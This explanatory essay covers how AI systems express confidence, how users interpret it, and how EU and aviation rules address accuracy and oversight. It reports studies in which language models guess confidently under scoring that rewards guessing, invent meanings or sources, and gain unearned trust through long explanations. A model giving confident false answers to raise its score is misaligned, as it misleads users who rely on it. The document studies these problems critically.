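A user can ask a chatbot how sure it is, but the model generates a figure such as "90%" in the same way as the rest of its reply, so the figure may also be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues cite earlier work in which such stated figures were less accurate than confidence values taken from token probabilities.

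*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 unpublished questions. It used the Brier score, which is the average of

(stated confidence − result)²

where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Suppose each question has four options. Someone who picks at random and honestly states 25% gets a Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25², or 0.19. A model that is right 75% of the time but always states 99% gets 0.25, which is worse, because its confident errors cost so much.

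Several of the models did worse than a calibrated random guesser despite reasonable accuracy, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Two models beat the human tester, but one person is weak evidence for a comparison with people in general. Larger size and longer reasoning generally helped, but newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. A company that upgrades its chatbot should therefore test the stated confidence again, even if the new model is more accurate.

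### Sampling several answers

A developer can also ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. For the turbine question, the steps are as follows:

1. Put the question to the model ten times in separate chats, with settings that let the wording vary.
2. Use a language model to group the answers that mean the same thing.
3. Take the share of answers in the largest group as the measure of agreement.

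| Meaning | Wordings | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m/s | "25 m/s" (3), "90 km/h" (2), "25 metres per second" (2) | 7 |
| 28 m/s | "28 m/s" (2) | 2 |
| 30 m/s | "30 m/s" (1) | 1 |

Agreement is 70%. Without the second step, the largest group would be the three answers that read "25 m/s", and agreement would be 30%.

Some researchers instead measure how widely the answers spread across the groups. If p is the share of answers in a group, this measure, called semantic entropy, is

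−Σ p × ln p

It is 0.80 here. It would be zero if all ten answers had the same meaning and 2.30 if they all had different meanings. The developer still has to calibrate either measure on questions with known answers.

This method can't detect a mistake that the model repeats in every sample. Suppose the manufacturer lowered the shutdown speed from 25 m/s to 22 m/s last year, but nearly every document in the training data gives the old speed. All ten samples may then give 25 m/s, so agreement is 100% and semantic entropy is zero even though every answer is wrong. Taking a hundred samples instead of ten would not help.

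Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give an example of each outcome. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates. Sampling would have shown that it was guessing. They also asked it ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered two or three every time, so at least five of the ten answers agreed on the same wrong number. The model processes the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", which makes it bad at counting letters on every attempt. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and got the count right.

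A later experiment shows how many errors survive such a check. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*, put 4,326 short factual questions to four models released in 2025. With the check, each model answered twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the first answer stood; otherwise the model declined. The published scores imply these results, as percentages of all questions:

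| Model | Correct, no check | Wrong, no check | Declined, no check | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check | Declined, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

The check cut wrong answers by about two-thirds for three of the models but by only a third for Claude Opus 4.5. That model had already declined a third of the questions without the check, so most of its remaining errors may have been ones it would repeat. The check also triples the number of model runs. Kalai and colleagues did not tune the models or equalise their costs, so the table is a poor guide to which model is best.

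### Why tests reward guessing

The check lowered every model's share of correct answers, so a developer whose model competes on accuracy would lose by adopting it, even though users would see far fewer false answers. This is the central argument of a preprint by Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI when they published it.

Their explanation starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Any such model can also be used to test whether a statement is valid, by counting the statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. If this test cannot separate a person's true birthday from the 364 false ones, the model will also generate false birthdays. Under certain assumptions, they prove that the share of false statements a model generates is at least roughly twice the test's error rate.

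This leads to a rule of thumb for facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should give false answers for at least 20% of birthdays. Models rarely get national capitals wrong, because those appear many times. Real training data contains many errors, but the result holds even if there are none.

Developers then train the model further, and at this stage they could teach it to decline. But most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. Under this scoring, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that declines when it is unsure.

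Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers use benchmark scores to choose their data, training methods and final models, so this scoring can encourage guessing even if nobody intends it. In an example from the *Nature* article, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than its GPT-5-mini on the same factual questions, but o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors.

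### A penalty for wrong answers

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. A model with a probability p of being right gets, on average,

p − (1 − p) × L

Now choose a threshold t and set the penalty to L = t / (1 − t). Answering pays if

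p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) > 0

Multiplying both sides by (1 − t) gives p × (1 − t) > (1 − p) × t, which simplifies to p > t. The model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds the threshold. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25, or 3. (The preprint misprints it as 2, while the *Nature* article has the right figure.)

For the engineer's question, suppose the model's chance of being right is 70%:

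| Threshold | Penalty for an error | Average score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.7 | Answer |
| 50% | 1 | 0.4 | Answer |
| 75% | 3 | −0.2 | "I don't know" |
| 90% | 9 | −2.0 | "I don't know" |

This is another form of Chow's rule from the first section. Declining scores 1 point less than a correct answer, and an error scores 1 + L points less, so the threshold is 1 − 1 / (1 + L). A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving 75% credit for "I don't know".

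In the *Nature* experiment, stating the scoring changed what the models did. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 46% of the questions correctly when told to make its best guess, compared with 37% when the scoring was unstated. All four models declined more often as the threshold rose. The consistency check now improved every model's average score at every penalty, so a developer would have a reason to adopt it. (With no penalty, the models used the second answer to pick the better of the two instead of declining.)

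The models still declined far too few questions. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by replying "I don't know" to every question.

A second-hand result points the same way. According to the blog Live in the Future, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had a record accuracy of 57% on its knowledge test and a "hallucination rate" of 86%. That rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right. Of every 100 questions, it answered 57 correctly and about 37 wrongly, and declined about 6. Its average score per question is 0.20 with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, but −0.54 with a penalty of 3.

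The blog calls this outcome "structurally inevitable". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the preprint, rejects that view because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain. The pretraining result and OpenAI's reply can both be right, since a model can avoid every false answer by answering fewer questions.

### Objections and adoption

Benchmarks may be only part of the cause. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that developers also train models on the preferences of human raters, who often favour confident, fluent answers over hedged ones, so a model can earn a better rating by sounding sure. If this effect is strong, developers will have to change what they ask raters to reward as well as how benchmarks are scored.

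Users also rarely state a threshold. Someone checking a drug dose and someone settling a bet may type similar questions, so the chatbot has to work out how bad an error would be. Kalai and colleagues concede that ordinary tests resemble real questions more closely in this respect. They also concede that scoring answers only as "correct, wrong or declined" is crude. "Some time in autumn" is a true and possibly useful answer to the question about Kalai's birthday, but a test that requires a date has no good way to score it.

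The *Nature* experiment shows that a different scoring rule would favour one technique for reducing errors. The more serious gap is that the experiment did not include training a model under that rule, so it cannot show how far false answers would fall if developers adopted the rule.

There are some signs of adoption. Kalai and colleagues credit the system card (the developer's published test report) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, with using a "net score" that adds a point for a correct answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer. This sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%, which is much better than 0% but too low for a drug dose. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, but don't quantify the differences. Some school and university entrance exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions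 of the American SAT, have used penalties for decades, with the marking scheme printed in the instructions.

### What users believe after reading an answer

A chatbot's well-calibrated confidence estimate helps users only if it reaches them. Steyvers and colleagues measured how much of that information users receive. In their first experiment, 122 people read answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o and, without seeing the model's confidence, estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

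When a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the model's own confidence was higher for the right answer in 75% to 78% of pairs. The participants' estimates were higher for the right answer in only 59% or 60% of pairs, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also greatly overestimated how often the models were right.

The choice of questions may explain part of that overestimate. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the model had low confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Participants who expected a chatbot to be as accurate as it is on everyday questions would have been too optimistic. But the choice of questions does not explain why participants were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

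In the second experiment, another 179 people saw explanations that varied in length and began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Participants believed answers much more when the wording was more confident. They also trusted answers with long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words) more than those with short ones (24 to 34 words), and trusted a bare statement of about nine words the least. Yet the longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A chatbot that pads its replies may therefore gain trust it has not earned.

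Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's confidence, to estimate what would happen if it always did. Participants' estimates came closer to the model's real accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones, but their own final answers did not improve. When participants overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. Like Zhang's volunteers in the income experiment, they could tell which answers were doubtful but could not supply better ones.

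These models are old, and newer ones make different mistakes. The effect of length will probably last longer because it depends on readers as much as on models.

### What people take "confidence" to mean

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) studied confidence labels and source links in a chat. Several of the researchers worked at Meta, which has its own chatbot. The team interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29, surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly, and ran an experiment with 5,151 more.

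All eight interviewees wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what that meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she would not need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview. This is the rain-forecast problem again, and it is dangerous here because a person who thinks "85%" means the answer has already been checked will not check it.

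In the survey, 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health or medical advice, compared with 59% for everyday information. About 95% said they verified answers at least sometimes, mostly by searching online or looking at the chatbot's sources. Asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common methods.

In the experiment, each participant studied one screenshot of a chat for at least 30 seconds. The question was about watering a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The answer was either right or wrong, and it came with one of six displays:

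- no indicator;
- a label reading high or low confidence;
- the same label in a more prominent bubble;
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%;
- icons of sources;
- icons of sources with a sentence that sounded confident or doubtful.

Participants rated the answer and the chatbot, learned whether the answer was correct, and rated the chatbot again.

The displays made little difference. Trust was highest with the plain label and lowest with the percentage, although most interviewees had said they preferred percentages. The confidence levels shown were unrelated to whether the answers were correct, but they affected accuracy ratings as much as correctness did. Across the displays that expressed confidence, participants rated the accuracy of answers marked high confidence at an average of 3.77 out of 5, and those marked low confidence at 3.62. Correct and incorrect answers also averaged 3.77 and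 3.62, respectively.

Warren and colleagues attached high and low confidence labels to right and wrong answers alike, so no participant could have used the labels to spot errors. Their experiment therefore measures how persuasive the labels are, and a separate test with calibrated labels would be needed to show whether they are useful.

The differences between displays disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. This is to be expected, because each participant had seen only one answer, and knowing whether it was right was much better evidence than any confidence label could give. Trust rose by 0.45 points on average if the answer had been right and fell by 1.42 if it had been wrong. We can infer little from this about daily use, where most people are never reliably told whether each answer is right.

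Trust fell somewhat further after high-confidence answers than after low-confidence ones, so Warren and colleagues suggest that developers err toward understating confidence. Part of the larger fall may be due to the higher ratings those answers started with. But Li and colleagues' city experiment showed that people reject more correct answers when confidence is understated.

Participants trusted the medical answers least, whichever display they saw. But they only looked at a screenshot and had no decision to make, so someone who is ill and deciding whether to take a tablet may not be as cautious.

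### Experts who could mute the AI

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed people making decisions that mattered to them. In two trivia tournaments, 23 experienced players formed nine teams and worked with 16 AI agents built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A team could let its agents answer some questions without seeing their answers first. A wrong answer could lose the team points and always shut it out of the question, so teams could also mute an agent for the rest of the game.

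Muting was worthwhile for eight of the nine teams, which together gained 79% of the points that perfect muting would have. But teams made only 9% of muting decisions at the best moment and 73% too late, often after the agent had already lost them points. In one case, an agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the correct answer was "Christ", and the team asked to mute it immediately.

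On other questions, the team first agreed on its own answer. It then saw the answers, confidence values and explanations of two AI agents, and made a final choice:

| Answer | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Team's first answer | 42.8% |
| One of the two agents, chosen at random | 59.4% |
| Better of the two agents on each question | 77.6% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

Unlike most of the volunteers in the previous section, the teams did better than a perfect choice between their two agents would have. The teams' weak spots differed from the agents', partly because the organisers had chosen questions that were not equally hard for people and AI.

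Confidence values contributed almost nothing. Teams cited them in 2.2% of the decisions where they revised an answer with AI help, and were right in 52.3% of those cases. One reason is that each agent had its own scale. On one question, an agent answered "carbon" with 93% confidence, while another gave the right answer, "nitrogen", with 87%. A system that shows several models side by side has to calibrate them on the same questions first, or the higher figure will often come from the model that overstates its confidence more.

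Teams relied far more on agreement, which they cited in 54.8% of those decisions. This usually worked but had the same weakness as sampling. When one agent repeated the team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other agent's correct answer 64.5% of the time. Overall, 1.7% of teams gave up a correct answer, but more than 10% did so when both agents agreed on a wrong one.

The players also got better at choosing the right agent when the two disagreed, and their success rate rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament. They had quick feedback, as in Li and Steyvers' dots experiment, and they could read the agents' explanations. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when the explanation cited specific clues from the question. But the study did not vary the explanations at random, so the agents that cited clues may also have been better in other ways.

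### What chatbots show their users

Current chatbots help users judge an answer mainly by linking to sources. Warren and colleagues name ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as products that provide citations or links. A link lets the user check a claim without relying on the model's confidence, but chatbots sometimes misrepresent a source or invent one, and some interviewees had followed links to pages that did not exist. Others said they would not click if they were in a hurry. They preferred a short excerpt from the source directly below the claim, which takes seconds to compare with the answer.

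Another option is to highlight individual claims. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which colouring phrases by how likely they were to be factual made answers easier to check. In another experiment, highlighting uncertain parts reduced over-reliance but also made people reject more correct answers. One advantage of highlighting is that it can mark the restart speed in the turbine reply as doubtful without marking the other three claims.

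A chatbot can also decline to answer, which corresponds to an invalid output on a ship's display, but it does not always do so when it should. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for, and each gave a specific, wrong expansion. GPT-5 warned that the letters can mean different things, but then presented an invented phrase as one of the most common meanings. When a chatbot declines, it should give the reason. A user who reads "I could not find this" knows to look elsewhere, while a refusal on safety grounds does not mean that the answer is unknown.

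General disclaimers are much less informative than any of these. In Warren's experiment, the correct labetalol answer gave a starting dose of 100 mg twice a day and the incorrect one 500 mg. Both answers ended with the same advice to consult a healthcare professional, so the advice, though sensible, cannot help a reader tell the safe dose from the dangerous one.

Suppose a chatbot makes 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false. If every answer carries the same disclaimer, each claim has a 5% chance of being false, and a careful user would have to check all 1,000. Suppose instead that the software flags 100 claims, including 35 of the false ones. A flagged claim then has a 35% chance of being false and an unflagged one 1.7% (15 of 900), so the user can find most of the errors by checking a tenth of the claims. But the 15 false claims without a flag may now look safer than they did under the general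 disclaimer, so the user should check the source for something like a drug dose even if it isn't flagged.

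## European rules on what users must be told

Companies that run general chatbots mostly decide for themselves what to tell users about reliability. For some other AI systems, the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, will set part of what the maker must tell users. Its strictest duties apply to AI systems it classes as high-risk. One group of these covers a list of sensitive uses, including remote face recognition and safety components in the electricity supply. The other covers AI in products that already need outside approval under EU safety law, such as many medical devices.

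These duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for the products. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates still stood in early October 2026.

### What the Act requires

Under Article 13, a high-risk system must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as a clinic or a police force. The maker must supply instructions that state the system's accuracy, how the maker measured it and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. If the Act covered the turbine system from the first section, the manual would have to give the 73% accuracy figure and warn that blurred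 photographs could lower it. Where appropriate, the instructions must also specify suitable input data and give the system's performance for particular groups of people.

Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" throughout the system's life and repeats that the maker must declare the accuracy level in the instructions.

Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people overseeing it during use can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stop it, and "disregard, override or reverse the output". The design must also help them "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, which the Act calls automation bias.

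Awareness alone may achieve little, since warnings hardly improved decisions in Li and colleagues' city experiment. The right to disregard an output helps only if the operator can tell which outputs to disregard.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as a search for a suspect's face in a database. Nobody may act on the result until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum work, so the people most exposed to a false match may not get the second check.

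The same resemblance could mislead both reviewers, as it could under Detroit's rules. Suppose each would accept 40% of false matches. Both would then accept 16% of them if their mistakes are unrelated, but close to 40% if they make the same mistakes. The rule does not require either reviewer to look at anything other than the two faces. Article 26 separately forbids police from making a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based on such a search alone. It does not specify how much other evidence they need, which Detroit's settlement partly did for its own police.

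### What the Act leaves open

Declaring a system's accuracy in the manual is different from showing a confidence value on the screen. The turbine company could print "73%" in its instructions and still show the engineer only the word "crack".

Article 14 requires that people be able to interpret an output correctly, which gives some support for a confidence display. *AI Application Operations* (2026), a research framework for organisations that use AI, links Article 14 to calibrated displays of uncertainty and to deferral. Both are sensible ways to comply, but Article 14 mentions neither, and the abilities it lists are required only "as appropriate and proportionate".

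The same is true of quality values. A manual can specify sharp, well-lit photographs even if the software doesn't check whether each photograph is sharp. The three articles also don't mention calibration. If a maker displays confidence values and outputs marked "90%" are right only 80% of the time, a regulator could argue that the values prevent correct interpretation, but the maker could plausibly dispute this.

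There is no general numerical minimum either. Article 9 requires makers to test their systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the purpose, but lets them define both. For most of the listed uses, makers also carry out their own conformity assessment. A maker can therefore choose a low threshold, pass its own test and accurately declare the result.

### Standards and guidelines

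Harmonised standards could settle some of this without any change to the Act. European standards bodies write them at the European Commission's request, and a maker that follows one is legally presumed to comply once the Commission has listed the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A standard could specify, for example, when a screen needs a confidence value or how to test calibration.

The Commission requested standards on transparency, human oversight and accuracy in 2023, but the work ran late. No harmonised standard for Articles 13 to 15 was available in November 2025, when the Commission gave the missing standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk duties. The standards bodies planned to cover all three subjects in a two-part standard, drafted as prEN 18229, but a draft gives no presumption of compliance.

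The Act also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying these articles. The Commission can use them to explain what "appropriate" means for a type of system, but not to add a binding minimum. Because a general standard has to cover both face recognition and the sorting of job applications, it is more likely to specify how to measure accuracy than to set a minimum level.

### Confidence and operating conditions in aviation

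Articles 13 to 15 do not apply directly to aircraft. The Act instead requires future aviation rules to take its high-risk requirements into account. It treats marine equipment the same way, which makes the EU's proposal to the IMO more important.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, has gone further than the Act on what a system must do while it is running. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. Several of its objectives correspond closely to the subjects of earlier sections:

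| Objective | What the system should be able to do |
|---|---|
| EXP-04 | Indicate the level of confidence in its output, based on measurements or a calculated uncertainty |
| EXP-05 | Check that its inputs lie within the conditions for which its performance is guaranteed |
| EXP-06 | Check that its outputs stay within specified performance limits |
| EXP-07 | Check that the confidence in its outputs stays within the specified level |

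EASA's objective EXP-04 calls for a confidence value, and EXP-07 calls for a minimum threshold, though EASA does not say how high it should be. EXP-05 serves the same purpose as a quality value, and another objective requires a record of all these checks.

The conditions in EXP-05 are called the operational design domain. EASA wants the system to monitor both the range and the distribution of its inputs. Suppose a maker has tested a camera system at brightness levels from 10 to 90, but only 1% of the test images were darker than 15. The range check would catch an image at level 5 but not a whole evening of images at level 12. Because the test results are weak evidence of how the system performs on such an evening, a check on the distribution should raise a warning. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a report by EASA and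 the Swiss company Daedalean, call this kind of distribution check essential for guaranteeing performance on new data.

Under the concept paper, when a check fails, pilots and other users should also learn of unsafe operating conditions in time to act, and their training should cover what to do. The explanation given to users should include the confidence value only "as needed", so a designer may keep it off the screen. That discretion seems right for pilots, who had little attention to spare in the icing experiment.

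Makers still have to define the operating domain themselves. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, proposes a table format for this because EASA has given developers no further guidance. A poorly defined domain weakens every check that depends on it. If the maker forgets to include low sun, for example, the software may report no problem when the camera image shows almost nothing.

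### From guidance to rules

EASA said the first issue of its concept paper provided usable objectives, but not definitive or detailed guidance. The papers can still be binding on a particular project, because EASA already applies them through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a product with features the existing rules don't cover.

EASA has proposed a general rule. Its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, sets out detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness in response to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025), it was the first part of a two-stage proposal and was open for comment for three months. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes its requirements as independent of technology. The same rule can therefore cover neural networks and whatever replaces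 them, but it is a poor place for a number that suits only one kind of detector.

In June 2026 the agency released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It extends the guidance to advanced automation in which the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). If nobody is there to read a confidence value, the software itself has to act on the threshold, for instance by switching to a simpler system.

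In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators in September, EASA (2026) said that having a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that regulators should ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in abnormal conditions as well as normal ones. It also proposed matching the assurance effort to how far people rely on an AI tool. A tool might need no qualification (official acceptance of the tool) if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, but should have it if people rely on the outputs without such checks. This approach is reasonable only if the verification works, and the experiments with volunteers give reason to doubt that it does when the checker sees the AI's answer first.

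### Deriving a minimum from a safety objective

Aviation also uses the severity of a failure to set how often it may happen, a method the AI Act lacks. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) applies this method to a neural network. Pai, who works at a NASA research centre, thinks current guidance, including EASA's concept paper, does not explain how to derive a performance requirement from a safety objective.

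The example is a camera system that looks for "No Entry" signs while an aircraft is taxiing and alerts the pilots before they enter a restricted area. The derivation runs as follows:

1. **Rate the harm.** A failed alert counts as "minor", since the pilots are also looking out for signs. The permitted rate for minor failures is one in 1,000 flight hours.
2. **Divide up the allowance.** An analysis of everything that can go wrong gives the sign detector a share of 4 failures in 10,000 flights. Pai halves this because an aircraft passes an average of two signs per flight. The detector may therefore miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations.
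3. **Set out the decision rule.** The network examines 12 images in the time available. The software confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of them, so the system fails if the network misses it in 7 or more.
4. **Work back to one image.** Let m be the probability that the network misses the sign in one image. If the images are independent, the chance of missing the sign altogether is

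   Σ (from i = 7 to 12) C(12, i) × mⁱ × (1 − m)¹²⁻ⁱ

   where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. This reaches the limit of 2 in 10,000 when m is about 12.4%.
5. **Add a margin.** Pai sets the requirement at 10%, which brings the calculated risk down to about 0.5 in 10,000. In tests, the network must therefore find the sign in at least 90% of the images that contain it.

Time is limited in the third step because the aircraft is moving. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, an aircraft covers about 46 m during the pilot's three-second reaction time and another 20 m while braking. If the system has to detect the sign from 85 m away, that leaves 19 m, or about 1.2 seconds.

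The requirement of 90% may look lax beside a goal of 99.98%, but the network has 12 chances to see each sign. The decision rule matters as much as the network, as the same formula shows for other rules. The last column uses an invented false-detection rate of 10% per image where there is no sign:

| Images that must show a sign | Highest tolerable miss rate per image | False alerts per 10,000 sequences without a sign |
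|---|---|---|
| 5 of 12 | 17% | 43 |
| 6 of 12 | 12% | 5 |
| 7 of 12 | 8% | 0.5 |

A looser rule lets the maker use a weaker network but gives the pilots more false alerts. Pai has not yet included false alerts in the derivation and accepts that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

A developer can then choose the confidence threshold. Suppose the network misses 14% of signs when it counts only detections with at least 80% confidence, and 9% when it counts those with at least 60%. Only the 60% threshold would meet the requirement. The lower threshold is safer here, provided that false alerts stay tolerable.

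### How far to trust the derived figure

The calculation depends heavily on the images being independent, and consecutive video images are not. If low sun hides a sign in one image, it probably hides it in the next 11 as well. In the extreme case, where the network detects a sign in either all 12 images or none, a network that misses the sign in 10% of images also misses 10% of signs, which is 500 times the permitted rate.

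Pai acknowledges the problem but argues that assuming independence is acceptable when setting the requirement, as long as the maker does not assume it when verifying the system. This defence is weaker than it sounds, because a network could pass the 90% test on single images and still miss far too many signs. The requirement for single images therefore cannot replace a test on whole approaches to a sign.

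Both tests are large. For single images, Pai wants the measured miss rate to lie within 1.2 percentage points of the true rate, half the gap between 10% and 12.4%, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a larger error. The number of images needed is

ln(2 / 0.001) / (2 × 0.012²) = 26,393

These must be independent images from representative conditions, so 26,393 frames from a few videos would not be enough. Pai notes that the formula is pessimistic and that other methods may need fewer images. The maker would need about 15,000 independent taxi operations without a miss to show directly, with 95% confidence, that the system misses a sign in no more than 2 of 10,000 operations.

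The choice of statistical model also affects the result. Pai adapted the system from an earlier study, which used a different probability distribution and got 5 of 12 images and a miss rate of up to 19%. By Pai's formula, that combination would miss a sign in about 4 of 10,000 operations, twice the limit. The derivation also assumes that the camera works and that no other objects resemble the sign. Its advantage over a bare "90%" is that it states its assumptions, so a regulator can challenge each one.

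### Should the law set a number?

Binding minimums would make it harder for makers to choose standards that are easy to meet. They would also give buyers and inspectors figures to compare, and would help small clinics, which can't negotiate a minimum with their suppliers. Voluntary guidance can leave such minimums out, as the December 2025 guidance on industrial plants does.

A minimum confidence value would be the wrong number to put in a law, though, because the right minimum depends on how serious a mistake would be. It came to 87.5% for the turbine engineer and 99.9% for the pedestrian. A maker could also easily evade a legal minimum of, say, 90% by choosing a temperature well below 1, which would raise its confidence values without correcting any outputs.

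Minimum accuracy figures are harder to manipulate, but a maker can still raise its measured accuracy by choosing easy test cases or by leaving out cases without a result, as some eye-screening studies did. Any legal minimum would therefore have to specify the test conditions and count the cases without a result.

The aviation approach avoids most of these problems by limiting how often a harmful failure may occur and leaving the maker to work out the confidence threshold for its own system. With Pai's decision rule, a safety objective 100 times stricter would cut the tolerable miss rate per image from about 12% to 6%. The maker could meet the stricter objective with a better network, more images or a different rule. Regulators should set such limits wherever they can agree on what counts as a failure and how serious it is, as they probably could for a missed sign or an undetected case of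 severe eye disease.

Setting a minimum score would be much harder for police face recognition, because no authority has agreed on a tolerable rate of wrongful arrests and the harm depends on what officers do with a lead. Rules on evidence, like those in Detroit's settlement, are more useful there than a minimum score.

In either case, the law could require better figures without setting a minimum. Makers of high-risk systems will have to declare an accuracy level anyway. A standard under Article 13 could also require them to state how many outputs just above the threshold were right and how many cases got no result.
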